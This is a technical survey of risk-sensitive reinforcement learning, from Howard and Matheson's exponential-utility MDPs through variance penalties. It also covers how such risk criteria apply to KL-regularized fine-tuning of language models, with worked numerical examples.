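# Classical risk-sensitive reinforcement learning and its transfer to language-model training

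## Risk in sequential decisions and in single-turn fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Its usual goal is the highest average reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the average with another summary of the outcomes, such as one that gives bad outcomes more weight than good ones. The theory dates from 1972, when Howard and Matheson applied an exponential utility to sequential decisions, and it developed mostly in operations research, finance and control. Researchers have since applied it to training language models, where the risk has a quite different origin, and it isn't obvious which of the old results still hold there.

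### Returns and risk measures

The standard model of a sequential decision is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state given the current state and action. A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. An episode runs from a starting state to an end, and its return R is the sum of its rewards. Actions and transitions can be random, so a policy produces a distribution of returns. The risk-neutral theory compares policies only by the mean of that distribution, E[R].

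Two options with the same mean payoff may not be equally good. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, compare a sure payment of 50 with a lottery that pays 1000 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Both have a mean of 50, yet most people take the sure payment. Someone who has to pay a bill of 50 tomorrow has good reason to do so. But if a player may draw from the lottery 20 times and keep only the best prize, the chance of at least one win is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The best prize is then worth about 640 on average, which makes the lottery a much better choice. The mean is the right target when payoffs add up over many rounds, but not when a single bad draw does damage that good draws can't repair, or when only the best draw counts.

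Both cases occur with language models. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue against limiting average harmfulness because the scores of good outputs can offset those of toxic ones. In mathematics and programming, however, a user with a reliable checker can sample several answers and keep one that works.

A risk measure is a rule ρ that turns a distribution of returns into one number, where higher is better. It is monotone if a return that is never lower than another always gets at least as high a number. One way to build such a rule is the certainty equivalent, the sure return that a decision-maker values as much as the uncertain one. Under exponential utility this gives the entropic criterion, (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], which is risk-seeking for positive λ and risk-averse for negative λ (much of the older literature uses the opposite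 sign). The criterion values the lottery at about 5 when λ = −0.01 and about 700 when λ = 0.01, but values the sure payment at 50 for every λ. Another common rule, conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), takes the mean of the worst fraction α of returns, which is 0 for the lottery at α = 0.5.

### Fine-tuning on one response per prompt

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After the initial training on large amounts of text, developers often fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning. In the simplest form, each episode is a single turn in which the training program picks a prompt x, the model samples a response y with probability π(y|x), and a reward function assigns a score r(x,y).

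The score may come from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons of responses. The procedure is then called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score may also come from a program that checks the answer and gives 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In that case, the mean reward on a prompt is the pass rate p, the probability that a sampled response is correct. Training commonly draws N responses to the same prompt, but each is a separate episode with one reward.

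Training adjusts the model's parameters θ in the direction that raises the expected reward J. The policy gradient gives that direction:

∇J(θ) = E[(r(x,y) − b(x)) ∇ log π_θ(y|x)]

The formula uses the identity ∇π = π ∇ log π to turn the gradient of an average into an average over samples that the model can draw. The baseline b(x) is any number that doesn't depend on the response. It reduces noise and leaves the gradient unchanged, since the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it less likely. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual estimate from N responses, with the mean of the N rewards as the baseline. Because each reward is included in its own baseline, the estimate is on average (N − 1)/N times the true gradient. For the mean reward,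 this is harmless because it makes the step a little shorter without changing its direction.

Most treatments add a penalty that holds the trained policy near the reference policy π_ref, the model from which fine-tuning starts. The KL-regularized objective is

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the statistical reason for paying it: the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model had training data and where the language is known to be reasonable.

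This objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, multiply the reference probability of every response by exp(r/β) and divide by the total:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π_opt/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective for a single prompt leaves

J_β(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

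The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only at π = π_opt. So π_opt is the unique optimum, and its value is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result this way, using only the fact that KL is never negative. He traces the exponential form to control work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and adds that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

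For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. At β = 1 the three weights are 0.5, 0.4e ≈ 1.087 and 0.1e² ≈ 0.739. They sum to Z ≈ 2.326, so log Z ≈ 0.844.

| Policy | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Optimum, β = 10 | 0.470 | 0.415 | 0.115 |
| Optimum, β = 1 | 0.215 | 0.467 | 0.318 |
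| Optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.332 | 0.612 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

At β = 1 the optimum still gives the middle response most often. Its mean reward is about 1.10 and its penalty about 0.26, for a net score of 0.844, compared with 0.6 for the reference policy. A policy that always gave the third response would receive a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log 10 ≈ 2.30, for a net score of −0.30, which is worse than the reference policy's. As β shrinks, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those with nonzero probability under the reference policy. This limit matters in practice because several groups train with no penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites four works that report better performance at β = 0.

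### One action or a chain of tokens

Researchers describe single-turn fine-tuning in two ways. In the first, the whole response is one action. The model receives a prompt, produces a response and gets a reward, and there is no next state. This is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context. In the second, each token is an action. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) sets out this token-level MDP. The state is the text so far, and transitions are deterministic because each one only appends the chosen token to the text. The reward for the response arrives only with the last token.

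Rafailov and colleagues see something of a contradiction in the standard practice of learning the reward function as if for a bandit and then optimizing token by token. For the expected reward, at least, the bandit and token-level descriptions have the same gradient, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, which makes log π(y|x) a sum over tokens. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) works through the calculation and recovers the bandit formulation.

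The penalty splits in the same way. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, show that the expected per-token KL penalties add up to the penalty on the whole response. An implementation can thus charge each token β log(π/π_ref) as it goes, and the total over the episode is the regularized reward,

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

The average of this quantity is exactly J_β. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many implementations include the penalty in the reward before computing anything else, and many others keep it as a separate term in the loss. The two conventions express the same objective for an average but generally not for a risk measure, because applying a nonlinear rule to the regularized reward is different from applying it to the reward and then subtracting a penalty.

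Fine-tuning can treat a whole response as one action in a bandit or each token as an action in a token-level MDP. A static risk measure evaluates the distribution of the whole return once, and that distribution is the same in both models. A nested risk measure works backwards, evaluating at each step the risk of the next step's value, so it depends on what counts as a step. A 500-token response has one step in the bandit and 500 in the token-level MDP.

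### Where the randomness comes from

*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the randomness of the return in a general MDP to the environment's dynamics and the policy. The same action can lead to different states or rewards, and the policy can choose different actions in the same state. In classical problems, risk comes largely from parts of the environment that the decision-maker doesn't control, such as demand for a warehouse manager or prices for an investor. The return is therefore uncertain even under a deterministic policy, and the decision-maker has to choose among distributions, some with a higher mean and some with a milder worst case.

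Single-turn fine-tuning lacks this source of risk. With one prompt and a reward function that gives a particular response the same score every time, all the randomness in the return comes from the model's own sampling, because no outside event intervenes between the prompt and the reward. Training adjusts the sampling probabilities, so the model can eliminate the risk by learning to give the same response every time.

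Without a KL penalty, therefore, risk and reward do not conflict at the optimum. Let y₁ be a response with the highest reward for the prompt, which exists because the vocabulary and the length of responses are finite. Under any policy, the reward R of a sampled response is at most r(x,y₁), so ρ(R) ≤ ρ(r(x,y₁)) for every monotone risk measure ρ. Always answering y₁ is thus optimal for the mean, for the entropic criterion at any λ and for CVaR at any α. In the three-response example, risk-averse and risk-seeking decision-makers would both choose the third response.

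The argument here depends on monotonicity. For example, the mean plus the variance is a risk-seeking objective that isn't monotone. Under it, a policy that always earns 2 scores 2, but a policy that earns 2 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise scores 2.25, because its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. A variance penalty isn't monotone in general either, but it still favors y₁ in this setting because y₁ has the highest mean and no variance.

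The classical theory has no such shortcut, because an action leads to a distribution of outcomes and there may be no action that is best in every case. *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models* (2012) finds that a randomized policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one, which never happens when the objective is expected value.

The argument applies to one prompt at a time. Over a set of prompts, giving the best response to each is still optimal, but the return varies because some prompts allow higher rewards than others and the policy does not control which prompt comes up. A grader that scores the same response differently on different occasions also reintroduces randomness from outside the policy. Under a risk-neutral criterion, one can replace such a reward with its mean, but *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) points out that random rewards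 are themselves a risk under a risk-sensitive criterion.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) accepts the assumption of deterministic transitions for non-interactive text completion but rejects it for multi-turn agents, where user replies and tool outputs enter the text from outside. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the assumption for agents if the environment has no randomness of its own, and gives background processes and simultaneous edits to one file as cases where it fails.

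With a KL penalty, the argument fails even for a single prompt. The regularized reward of a response depends on how often the policy gives it, so no response is best regardless of the policy. In the example with β = 1, the third response's regularized reward fell from the highest to −0.30 once the policy gave that response every time. Reducing risk and maximizing reward can therefore favor different policies again, because of the penalty rather than the environment.

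How much of the classical theory applies to this setting depends on three questions. The first concerns time consistency, the property that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best at every later point. Many risk measures lack it in a general MDP, where new information arrives from the environment partway through, but it is unclear how much of this problem remains when the only new information is the model's own last token. The second concerns estimator bias. The average of N rewards is an unbiased estimate for any N, but a quantile or the logarithm of an average is not, and N is often small in fine-tuning. The third is what a risk parameter changes in the trained model if every monotone risk measure has the same best response without the penalty, and whether that change comes from a different optimum or from a different path towards the same one.

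## Exponential utility in Markov decision processes, from 1972

*Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) studies a decision-maker with constant risk sensitivity. For such a decision-maker, adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by that amount, so past winnings don't affect which gamble is better. Among increasing utility functions, only the linear and exponential ones have this property. The certainty equivalent is the mean under linear utility and the entropic criterion (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] under exponential utility.

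### The multiplicative recursion

The method relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product. Write R_t for the sum of the rewards from step t to the end. Since R_t = r_t + R_{t+1},

exp(λR_t) = exp(λr_t) exp(λR_{t+1})

Suppose the decision-maker takes action a in state s and then follows some plan. Let Z_t(s,a) be the mean of exp(λR_t), and let Z_{t+1}(s') be the mean of exp(λR_{t+1}) starting from the next state s'. The immediate reward r(s,a) doesn't depend on s', so its factor comes out of the average:

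Z_t(s,a) = exp(λr(s,a)) Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) Z_{t+1}(s')

The certainty equivalent is V = (1/λ) log Z. Taking logarithms, dividing by λ and choosing the best action gives

V_t(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + (1/λ) log Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) exp(λV_{t+1}(s')) }

The computation starts from V = 0 at the end and works backwards. Choosing the best action separately in each state is safe because the right-hand side increases with any V_{t+1}(s'), whatever the sign of λ. Rewards received before step t only multiply Z by a positive constant, which can't change the choice. The entropic criterion is therefore time-consistent, a property few other risk measures have.

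For example, suppose a decision-maker can take a safe route with a total reward of 2 or an uncertain route. The uncertain route gives a reward of 1 immediately, then leads with equal probability to a dead end with no further reward or to a junction. At the junction, the decision-maker chooses between a certain reward of 3 and an even chance of 5 or nothing.

The calculation begins at the junction, where the gamble has a mean of 2.5 but a certainty equivalent of log((1 + e⁵)/2) ≈ 4.31 at λ = 1 and −log((1 + e⁻⁵)/2) ≈ 0.69 at λ = −1. A risk-seeking decision-maker would gamble, and a risk-averse one would take the 3. One step earlier, the uncertain route is worth 1 + log((1 + e^4.31)/2) ≈ 4.63 at λ = 1 and 1 − log((1 + e⁻³)/2) ≈ 1.64 at λ = −1, so the risk-seeking decision-maker takes it and the risk-averse one takes the safe route.

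| Plan | λ = −1 | Mean (λ → 0) | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Uncertain route, then the sure 3 | 1.64 | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| Uncertain route, then the gamble | 1.29 | 2.25 | 4.63 |

The middle plan is best for every λ between about −0.48 and 0.16. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2024), in *Blackwell Optimality and Policy Stability for Long-Run Risk Sensitive Stochastic Control*, proved a similar result for finite Markov decision processes that run forever, under conditions that make the starting state irrelevant in the long run. The values of λ divide into countably many intervals, and essentially one policy is best within each, with possible exceptions at isolated values. If the risk-neutral optimum is unique, it remains best for λ close enough to zero.

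When a process runs forever, its total reward usually has no limit, so the criterion becomes the certainty equivalent per step. Under a fixed policy, each step multiplies the vector of Z values by a matrix with entries exp(λr(s))P(s'|s). After n steps the result grows like ρⁿ, where ρ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and the certainty equivalent per step is (1/λ) log ρ. Howard and Matheson's policy iteration maximizes this number over stationary policies, which treat a given state the same way at every step.

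### Variance and shifted probabilities

For small λ, the expansion log E[exp(λR)] = λE[R] + (λ²/2)Var(R) + O(λ³) gives

(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] = E[R] + (λ/2) Var(R) + O(λ²)

The criterion thus subtracts variance when λ is negative and adds it when λ is positive. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz note that the exponential form is easier to handle mathematically than the variance. The approximation is good only for λ near zero. In the example, the middle plan has a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 2.25. At λ = −0.1, both the approximation and the exact criterion give about 2.39, but at λ = −1 the approximation gives 1.38 and the exact value is 1.64.

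The criterion has a second form, which changes the probabilities and leaves the outcomes as they are. Let P be the true distribution of the next state and q any alternative, and let q* be the distribution proportional to P exp(λV). The identity that gave the optimum of the KL-regularized objective is pure algebra, so it also holds when its coefficient is negative. With V as the reward, P as the reference policy and β = 1/λ, it becomes

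E_q[V] − (1/λ) KL(q‖P) = (1/λ) log E_P[exp(λV)] − (1/λ) KL(q‖q*)

The last term is zero when q = q*. For positive λ, any other q makes the left side smaller, so the certainty equivalent is the maximum over q of E_q[V] − (1/λ) KL(q‖P). For negative λ, any other q makes it larger, so the certainty equivalent is the minimum over q of E_q[V] + (1/|λ|) KL(q‖P).

A risk-averse decision-maker therefore acts as if an adversary could shift the probabilities towards bad outcomes, subject to a penalty of 1/|λ| per unit of KL divergence. A risk-seeking one acts as if a helper could shift them towards good outcomes, subject to the same penalty. At λ = −1, the adversary in the example cuts the chance of reaching the junction from 0.5 to 0.047, which lowers the mean of the later rewards from 1.5 to 0.14. Adding the adversary's penalty of 0.50 and the immediate reward of 1 gives the 1.64 in the table. At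 λ = 1, the helper raises the chance to 0.987.

For the long-run average problem, the course notes *Risk Sensitive MDPs* identify this form with an Isaacs equation, the optimality condition of a dynamic game. Jacobson (1973) had found such a game in control theory, for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise. The KL form helps explain why the game appears there. Shifting the mean of Gaussian noise with variance σ² by m produces a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²), so the adversary's penalty is quadratic like the other costs.

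Whittle developed this theory further and described a limit on risk aversion. If the return R is −w², where w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance σ², then E[exp(λR)] is infinite for every λ at or below −1/(2σ²). If no policy can remove that noise, every policy is infinitely bad under the criterion, which Whittle called neurotic breakdown. This can't happen when returns are bounded, but bounded returns can still produce exponentials too large to compute with.

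### What discounting changes

Models of long processes often use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. In the risk-neutral theory, discounting simplifies matters, because the same equation holds at every step and some stationary policy is optimal. Exponential utility loses this advantage. If R' is the discounted return from the next state, then R = r + γR' and

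exp(λR) = exp(λr) exp(λγR')

From the next state on, the decision-maker faces the same kind of problem with λγ in place of λ:

V(s; λ) = max_a { r(s,a) + (1/λ) log Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) exp(λγV(s'; λγ)) }

*Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Naskar, Vivek and colleagues, 2026) traces this recursion to Chung and Sobel (1987). The risk parameter starts at λ and becomes λγᵗ after t steps, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a parameter of −1 shrinks to −0.35 after 10 steps and −0.005 after 50, so the decision-maker is almost risk-neutral about the distant future.

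Suppose, for example, that every step offers the same choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 1 or 4. The gamble is better when the risk parameter λ is above about −0.48. Starting from λ = −1 with γ = 0.9, the best plan takes the sure payment for the first seven steps and gambles at every later step, although the environment does not change. Jaquette (1976), in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes*, had already shown that optimal policies exist over an infinite horizon but need not be stationary.

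One remedy is to extend the state with more information. Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, do this to turn the problem into an ordinary MDP, for exponential utility and for other certainty equivalents. With exponential utility, the only extra information the recursion needs is the current value of λγᵗ. The difficulty also lessens as γ approaches 1. Bäuerle and colleagues show that, for γ close enough to 1, repeating forever the decision rule that an optimal discounted plan uses at some step n is optimal for the long-run average.

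Porteus (1975) instead changed the criterion, so that λ stays fixed:

V(s) = max_a { r(s,a) + (γ/λ) log Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) exp(λV(s')) }

This recursion takes the certainty equivalent of the next value, then discounts it. If two guesses for V differ by at most d, constant risk sensitivity keeps their certainty equivalents within d of each other, and discounting brings them within γd. Repeating the step therefore converges to a single solution, with a stationary optimal policy. In the repeated choice, the decision-maker with λ = −1 takes the sure payment every time. In *Risk-Sensitive Markov Control Processes*, Shen, Stannat and Obermayer (2011) discount in the same way, also to obtain stationary policies, for a much wider family of risk measures.

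The drawback is that Porteus's value is a nested risk measure, which the distribution of the discounted return alone doesn't determine. For a risk-averse decision-maker, it is also more conservative than the direct criterion because it applies the full λ to later risks. Accordingly, in the abstract of *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) claim only that the best policy under Porteus's value minimizes an upper bound on the expected exponential cost among stationary policies. Their appendix equates the two values, but this can't hold in general. The argument would need equality in Jensen's inequality for the concave function y^γ, which fails when the later return is random.

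Naskar and colleagues confirm that the two criteria can rank stationary policies differently. They also report that the gap is small when rewards are nonnegative and every stationary policy eventually reaches an absorbing state, where the process stops. In that case, Porteus's optimal exponential cost exceeds the best direct one by at most K(1 − γ), where K bounds the expected time to absorption.

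### Learning from sampled transitions

All these recursions use the transition probabilities, but a learning program usually has only sampled transitions. With a single sampled next state s', the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the plug-in estimate of (1/λ) log E[exp(λV(s'))] is V(s'). The average of V(s') is the ordinary mean, so the risk sensitivity is lost. The multiplicative recursion avoids this problem because Z is an average of exponentials, and a single sample gives an unbiased estimate of an average.

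Q-learning, a standard algorithm for unknown environments, stores a value for each state-action pair and, at each visit, moves it a little towards a newly sampled estimate. Borkar (2002) devised a version for exponential values in the long-run average problem. His version divides by the value of one fixed pair, which keeps the estimates from growing or shrinking without limit.

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002) avoided exponentials by transforming the temporal difference, the gap r + γV(s') − V(s) between a sampled estimate and the stored one. Their rule multiplies positive gaps by 1 + κ and negative gaps by 1 − κ, with κ between −1 and 1 (a positive κ is risk-seeking here, the reverse of their sign convention). If the reward is 1 or 4 with equal probability and κ = −0.5, the estimate settles where 0.5(4 − V) = 1.5(V − 1), at V = 1.75. The multipliers never exceed 2, so the updates don't explode.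 But this risk measure differs from the entropic criterion, and doubling all rewards doubles its value.

A few samples can dominate an average of exp(λR). If R is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of exp(λR) divided by its mean is the square root of exp(λ²σ²) − 1. For |λ|σ = 3 this ratio is about 90, so the standard error of the average falls to the size of the mean only after roughly 8,100 samples.

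The same problem affects policy gradients. Differentiating the entropic criterion gives

∇(1/λ) log E[exp(λR)] = (1/λ) E[exp(λR) ∇ log π] / E[exp(λR)]

where log π is the sum of the log-probabilities of the episode's actions. Each episode now has a weight proportional to exp(λR). Granados and Pacheco (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic*, prove a version that works step by step instead of with whole episodes. It averages over the states that the process would visit under the shifted probabilities of the dual form, which are optimistic or pessimistic depending on the sign of λ.

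Fei and co-authors studied how much this increases a learner's regret, the total shortfall from the best policy over all training episodes. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, their 2020 upper bounds grow with the square root of the number of episodes, times a factor exponential in |λ|H². They proved that some exponential dependence on |λ|H is unavoidable for algorithms with square-root regret. In 2021 they reduced the exponent in the upper bound to the order of |λ|H by analyzing the multiplicative recursion directly.

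A simple case shows why no algorithm can do much better. Let λ = 1 and H = 10, and suppose an action returns 10 with probability e⁻¹⁰, about 1 in 22,000, and 0 otherwise. Its mean return is less than 0.001, but its certainty equivalent is about log 2, or 0.69. A learner has to try the action tens of thousands of times to find out whether it can return 10. A risk-averse learner has the same difficulty detecting an equally rare large loss.

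### The algorithms of 2026

Borkar's algorithm is for the long-run average, and Thoppe and colleagues set out to provide Q-learning for the discounted, risk-averse case. They start from Porteus's recursion and offer two ways around the logarithm. The two-timescale algorithm keeps a fast running average g of the exponentials and moves the value estimates more slowly towards (γ/λ) log g, so that the logarithm applies to an average instead of to a single sample. The one-timescale algorithm stores x = exp(λQ/γ), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s. For negative λ, the recursion becomes

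x(s,a) = exp(λr(s,a)/γ) Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) [min_{a'} x(s',a')]^γ

which a single sampled transition estimates without bias. They proved that both algorithms converge. Their results on speed were more limited, and covered the two-timescale algorithm only with independent samples and the one-timescale algorithm only in the case of a single number.

Naskar and colleagues fill this gap with a finite-time analysis. The one-timescale algorithm is hard to analyze because the recursion brings two estimates closer together in ratio, while the update adds and subtracts. They therefore track the relative error x/x* − 1, where x is the estimate and x* is the solution, and show that an average step shrinks it by a fixed factor. After n steps along a single stream of experience, the error of both algorithms is of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, with step sizes that don't depend on the unknown transition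 probabilities. For the one-timescale algorithm, this result requires averaging the estimates over time and a unique best action in every state.

The rate is a poor guide to how long learning takes, because the constants in the bound contain the largest possible ratio between two values of x. For standard starting values, this ratio is exp(2|λ|r_max/(γ(1 − γ))), where r_max is the largest absolute reward. In their test, with λ = −10, r_max = 30 and γ = 0.9, the ratio is about 10²⁸⁹⁵. The bound therefore guarantees nothing at any practical n, although the algorithm may do far better than its bound.

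That test is a cliff walk on a 4 × 12 grid. The penalty is 1 per step and 30 per fall. The chance of slipping is 0.02 in the row beside the cliff, 0.8 in the middle row and zero in the top row. Ordinary Q-learning learns the short route along the edge, as does the one-timescale algorithm at λ = −0.0001. At λ = −10, both new algorithms learn routes farther from the cliff, and the one-timescale results vary less over the 10 runs. Porteus's criterion can therefore produce recognizably cautious behavior, at least on a problem small enough to store every value in a table.

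Larger problems need a neural network to approximate the values, and the size of the exponentials then makes training difficult. Granados and Pacheco show this on CartPole, where a cart has to keep a pole upright. With a reward of 1 per step, a return of 200 at λ = 1 gives a target of e²⁰⁰, but single-precision numbers overflow just above e⁸⁸. At λ = −1 the target is almost zero. When they trained a network to predict the exponential values directly, the values and gradients were enormous for positive λ and close to zero for negative λ. Only one of the four settings they tried (λ = ±0.1 and ±1) led to an optimal policy.

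Their method is an actor-critic, in which one network (the critic) estimates values and another (the actor) chooses actions. The critic outputs the logarithm x of the exponential value. The gradient of its error relative to a target with logarithm y is still proportional to eˣ(eˣ − eʸ), which they rewrite as exp(x + max(x,y)) times a factor between −1 and 1. Only the exponential can now grow very large, so they subtract a constant from its exponent and clip the result. With these changes, all four settings on CartPole led to optimal policies. In principle, clipping can reduce the influence of rare outcomes, which affect an exponential average through very large exponents.

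They also tested the method on three simulated robots, Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Ant, after adding regions where the reward is very noisy. The trained policies spent little time in those regions and had returns comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. The policies outperformed an earlier actor-critic for the same criterion on every task.

Some instability remains. In a separate grid test that stored the exponential values in a table, the estimates at λ = −10 exploded and the policy never reached its goal. Naskar and colleagues obtained cautious routes at the same λ on their own grid, so whether learning fails doesn't depend on λ alone. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that their stabilization may not work in every setting, that λ needs tuning for each task, and that their method has no regret guarantee.

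## Variance penalties, from 1982

For small λ, the entropic criterion is roughly the mean plus λ/2 times the variance. A more direct approach drops the exponential and scores a policy by

E[R] − c Var(R)

where the penalty c > 0 plays the part of −λ/2. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz trace this criterion to Markowitz's 1952 work in finance, where it is still popular. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, argue that people seem to know how to use a variance, whereas the coefficient of an exponential utility is hard to choose by intuition.

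Sometimes the variance is also what the decision-maker cares about. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of depositing material on manufactured parts that should all be alike. An unusually thick layer is then as much a fault as an unusually thin one. In most problems, though, an unusually high reward is not a fault, and much of the trouble with the criterion comes from penalizing it.

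### The variance recursion

Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave formulas for the variance and higher moments of the discounted return. The variance formula follows from the second moment. Fix a policy, and let J(s) and M(s) be the means of R and R² from state s. If R' is the return from the next state s', then R = r + γR' and

R² = r² + 2γrR' + γ²R'²

In an MDP the future depends on the past only through s', so once s' is known, R' has mean J(s') and R'² has mean M(s'). Therefore

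M(s) = E[r² + 2γrJ(s') + γ²M(s')]

The variance is V = M − J². Replacing M by V + J² on both sides, and using J(s) = E[r + γJ(s')], gives

V(s) = Var(r + γJ(s')) + γ² E[V(s')]

The first term measures how much the next step changes the expected total, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains after that step. Once J is known, the equation is linear in V. Tamar and colleagues proved a version for undiscounted episodes that end when they reach a fixed state.

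This recursion evaluates a given policy, but it doesn't show how to choose one. Write U = J − cV for the score. Then

U(s) = J(s) − c Var(r + γJ(s')) − cγ² E[V(s')]

An ordinary Bellman equation would have only U(s') on the right, but this one has J(s') and V(s') separately. The variance term also depends on how J(s') varies across the possible next states, so raising J(s') in one of them can lower the score at s. The best action in a state therefore depends on what would have happened in other states the agent could have reached instead.

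Suppose that c = 1 and that a coin toss leads either to a dead end worth 0 or to a junction that offers a choice between a sure 3 and a sure 1. At the junction, 3 is better. At the start, though, a plan to take the 3 has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, so it scores 1.5 − 2.25 = −0.75, while a plan to take the 1 scores 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The decision-maker therefore plans to take the 1, but wants to switch to the 3 on reaching the junction. Mannor and Tsitsiklis describe the same effect in someone who does unexpectedly well early on and then seeks losses to keep the variance small.

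Dynamic programming can minimize the variance of the return when every policy under consideration has the same mean return J in each state, because Var(r + γJ(s')) is then an ordinary cost that depends only on the state and action. *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2017) uses this kind of constraint to minimize the variance by policy iteration.

### Higher returns with lower scores

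The criterion fails monotonicity even for a single decision. With c = 1, a guaranteed reward of 0 scores 0. An even chance of 0 or 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, although its reward is never less than 0.

This failure can occur only when some return is far enough above the mean. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that the mean minus half the variance coincides with a monotone criterion as long as no return exceeds the mean by more than 1. For a penalty of c times the variance, rescaling the returns changes this limit to 1/(2c). In the example, the limit is 0.5, and the return of 4 exceeds its mean by 2. Large losses don't affect the limit.

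### Step variance, total variance and hardness

A variance penalty can apply to the total reward or to the variation from one step to the next. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, chose the second, with a penalty on variability in the stream of rewards. They treated both long-run average and discounted rewards. Their variables are state-action frequencies, which for the long-run average are the shares x(s,a) of steps spent in state s taking action a. The objective is then

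Σ x r − c [Σ x r² − (Σ x r)²]

and the constraints on x are linear, so the problem is a quadratic program when the transition probabilities are known.

Penalizing the per-step variance of the reward is different from penalizing the variance of the return. A process that alternates predictably between rewards of 0 and 10 has a per-step variance of 25, yet its total reward is certain. Bisi and co-authors (2020) showed that the variance of the discounted return is at most the per-step variance divided by (1 − γ)², if the per-step variance is calculated with discounted frequencies.

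Mannor and Tsitsiklis study the undiscounted total reward over a fixed number of steps in an MDP with known transition probabilities. They ask whether some policy gives this total a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v. They prove that this question is NP-hard, so no algorithm can answer it in polynomial time for every such MDP unless P = NP.

The proof uses a puzzle known to be hard, splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. It constructs a process that ends immediately with probability 1/2, for a total of 0. Otherwise the process passes through one state per number, and in each state the decision-maker chooses to gain or lose that number. The total has zero variance only if the gains and losses cancel, which is possible for 3, 5 and 8, because 3 + 5 = 8, but not for 3, 5 and 9. Anyone who could always tell whether a zero-variance policy exists could therefore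 tell whether the list can be split.

The difficulty comes from large numbers. For integer rewards with absolute value at most K, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an algorithm that decides, in time polynomial in K, whether some policy has a mean of exactly m and a variance of at most v. They also give an approximation for the original question. Both use the fact that E[R] and E[R²], unlike the variance, are linear in the probabilities of reaching each combination of state and past reward. But if the policy can depend only on the time and the current state, the question is strongly NP-hard, which means it stays hard even when all the numbers are small.

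Such a restriction can also make the best available policy worse. Suppose the first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the decision-maker then chooses a further reward of 0 or 1. A decision-maker who remembers the first reward can always bring the total to 1, with no variance, but one who sees only the current state can't.

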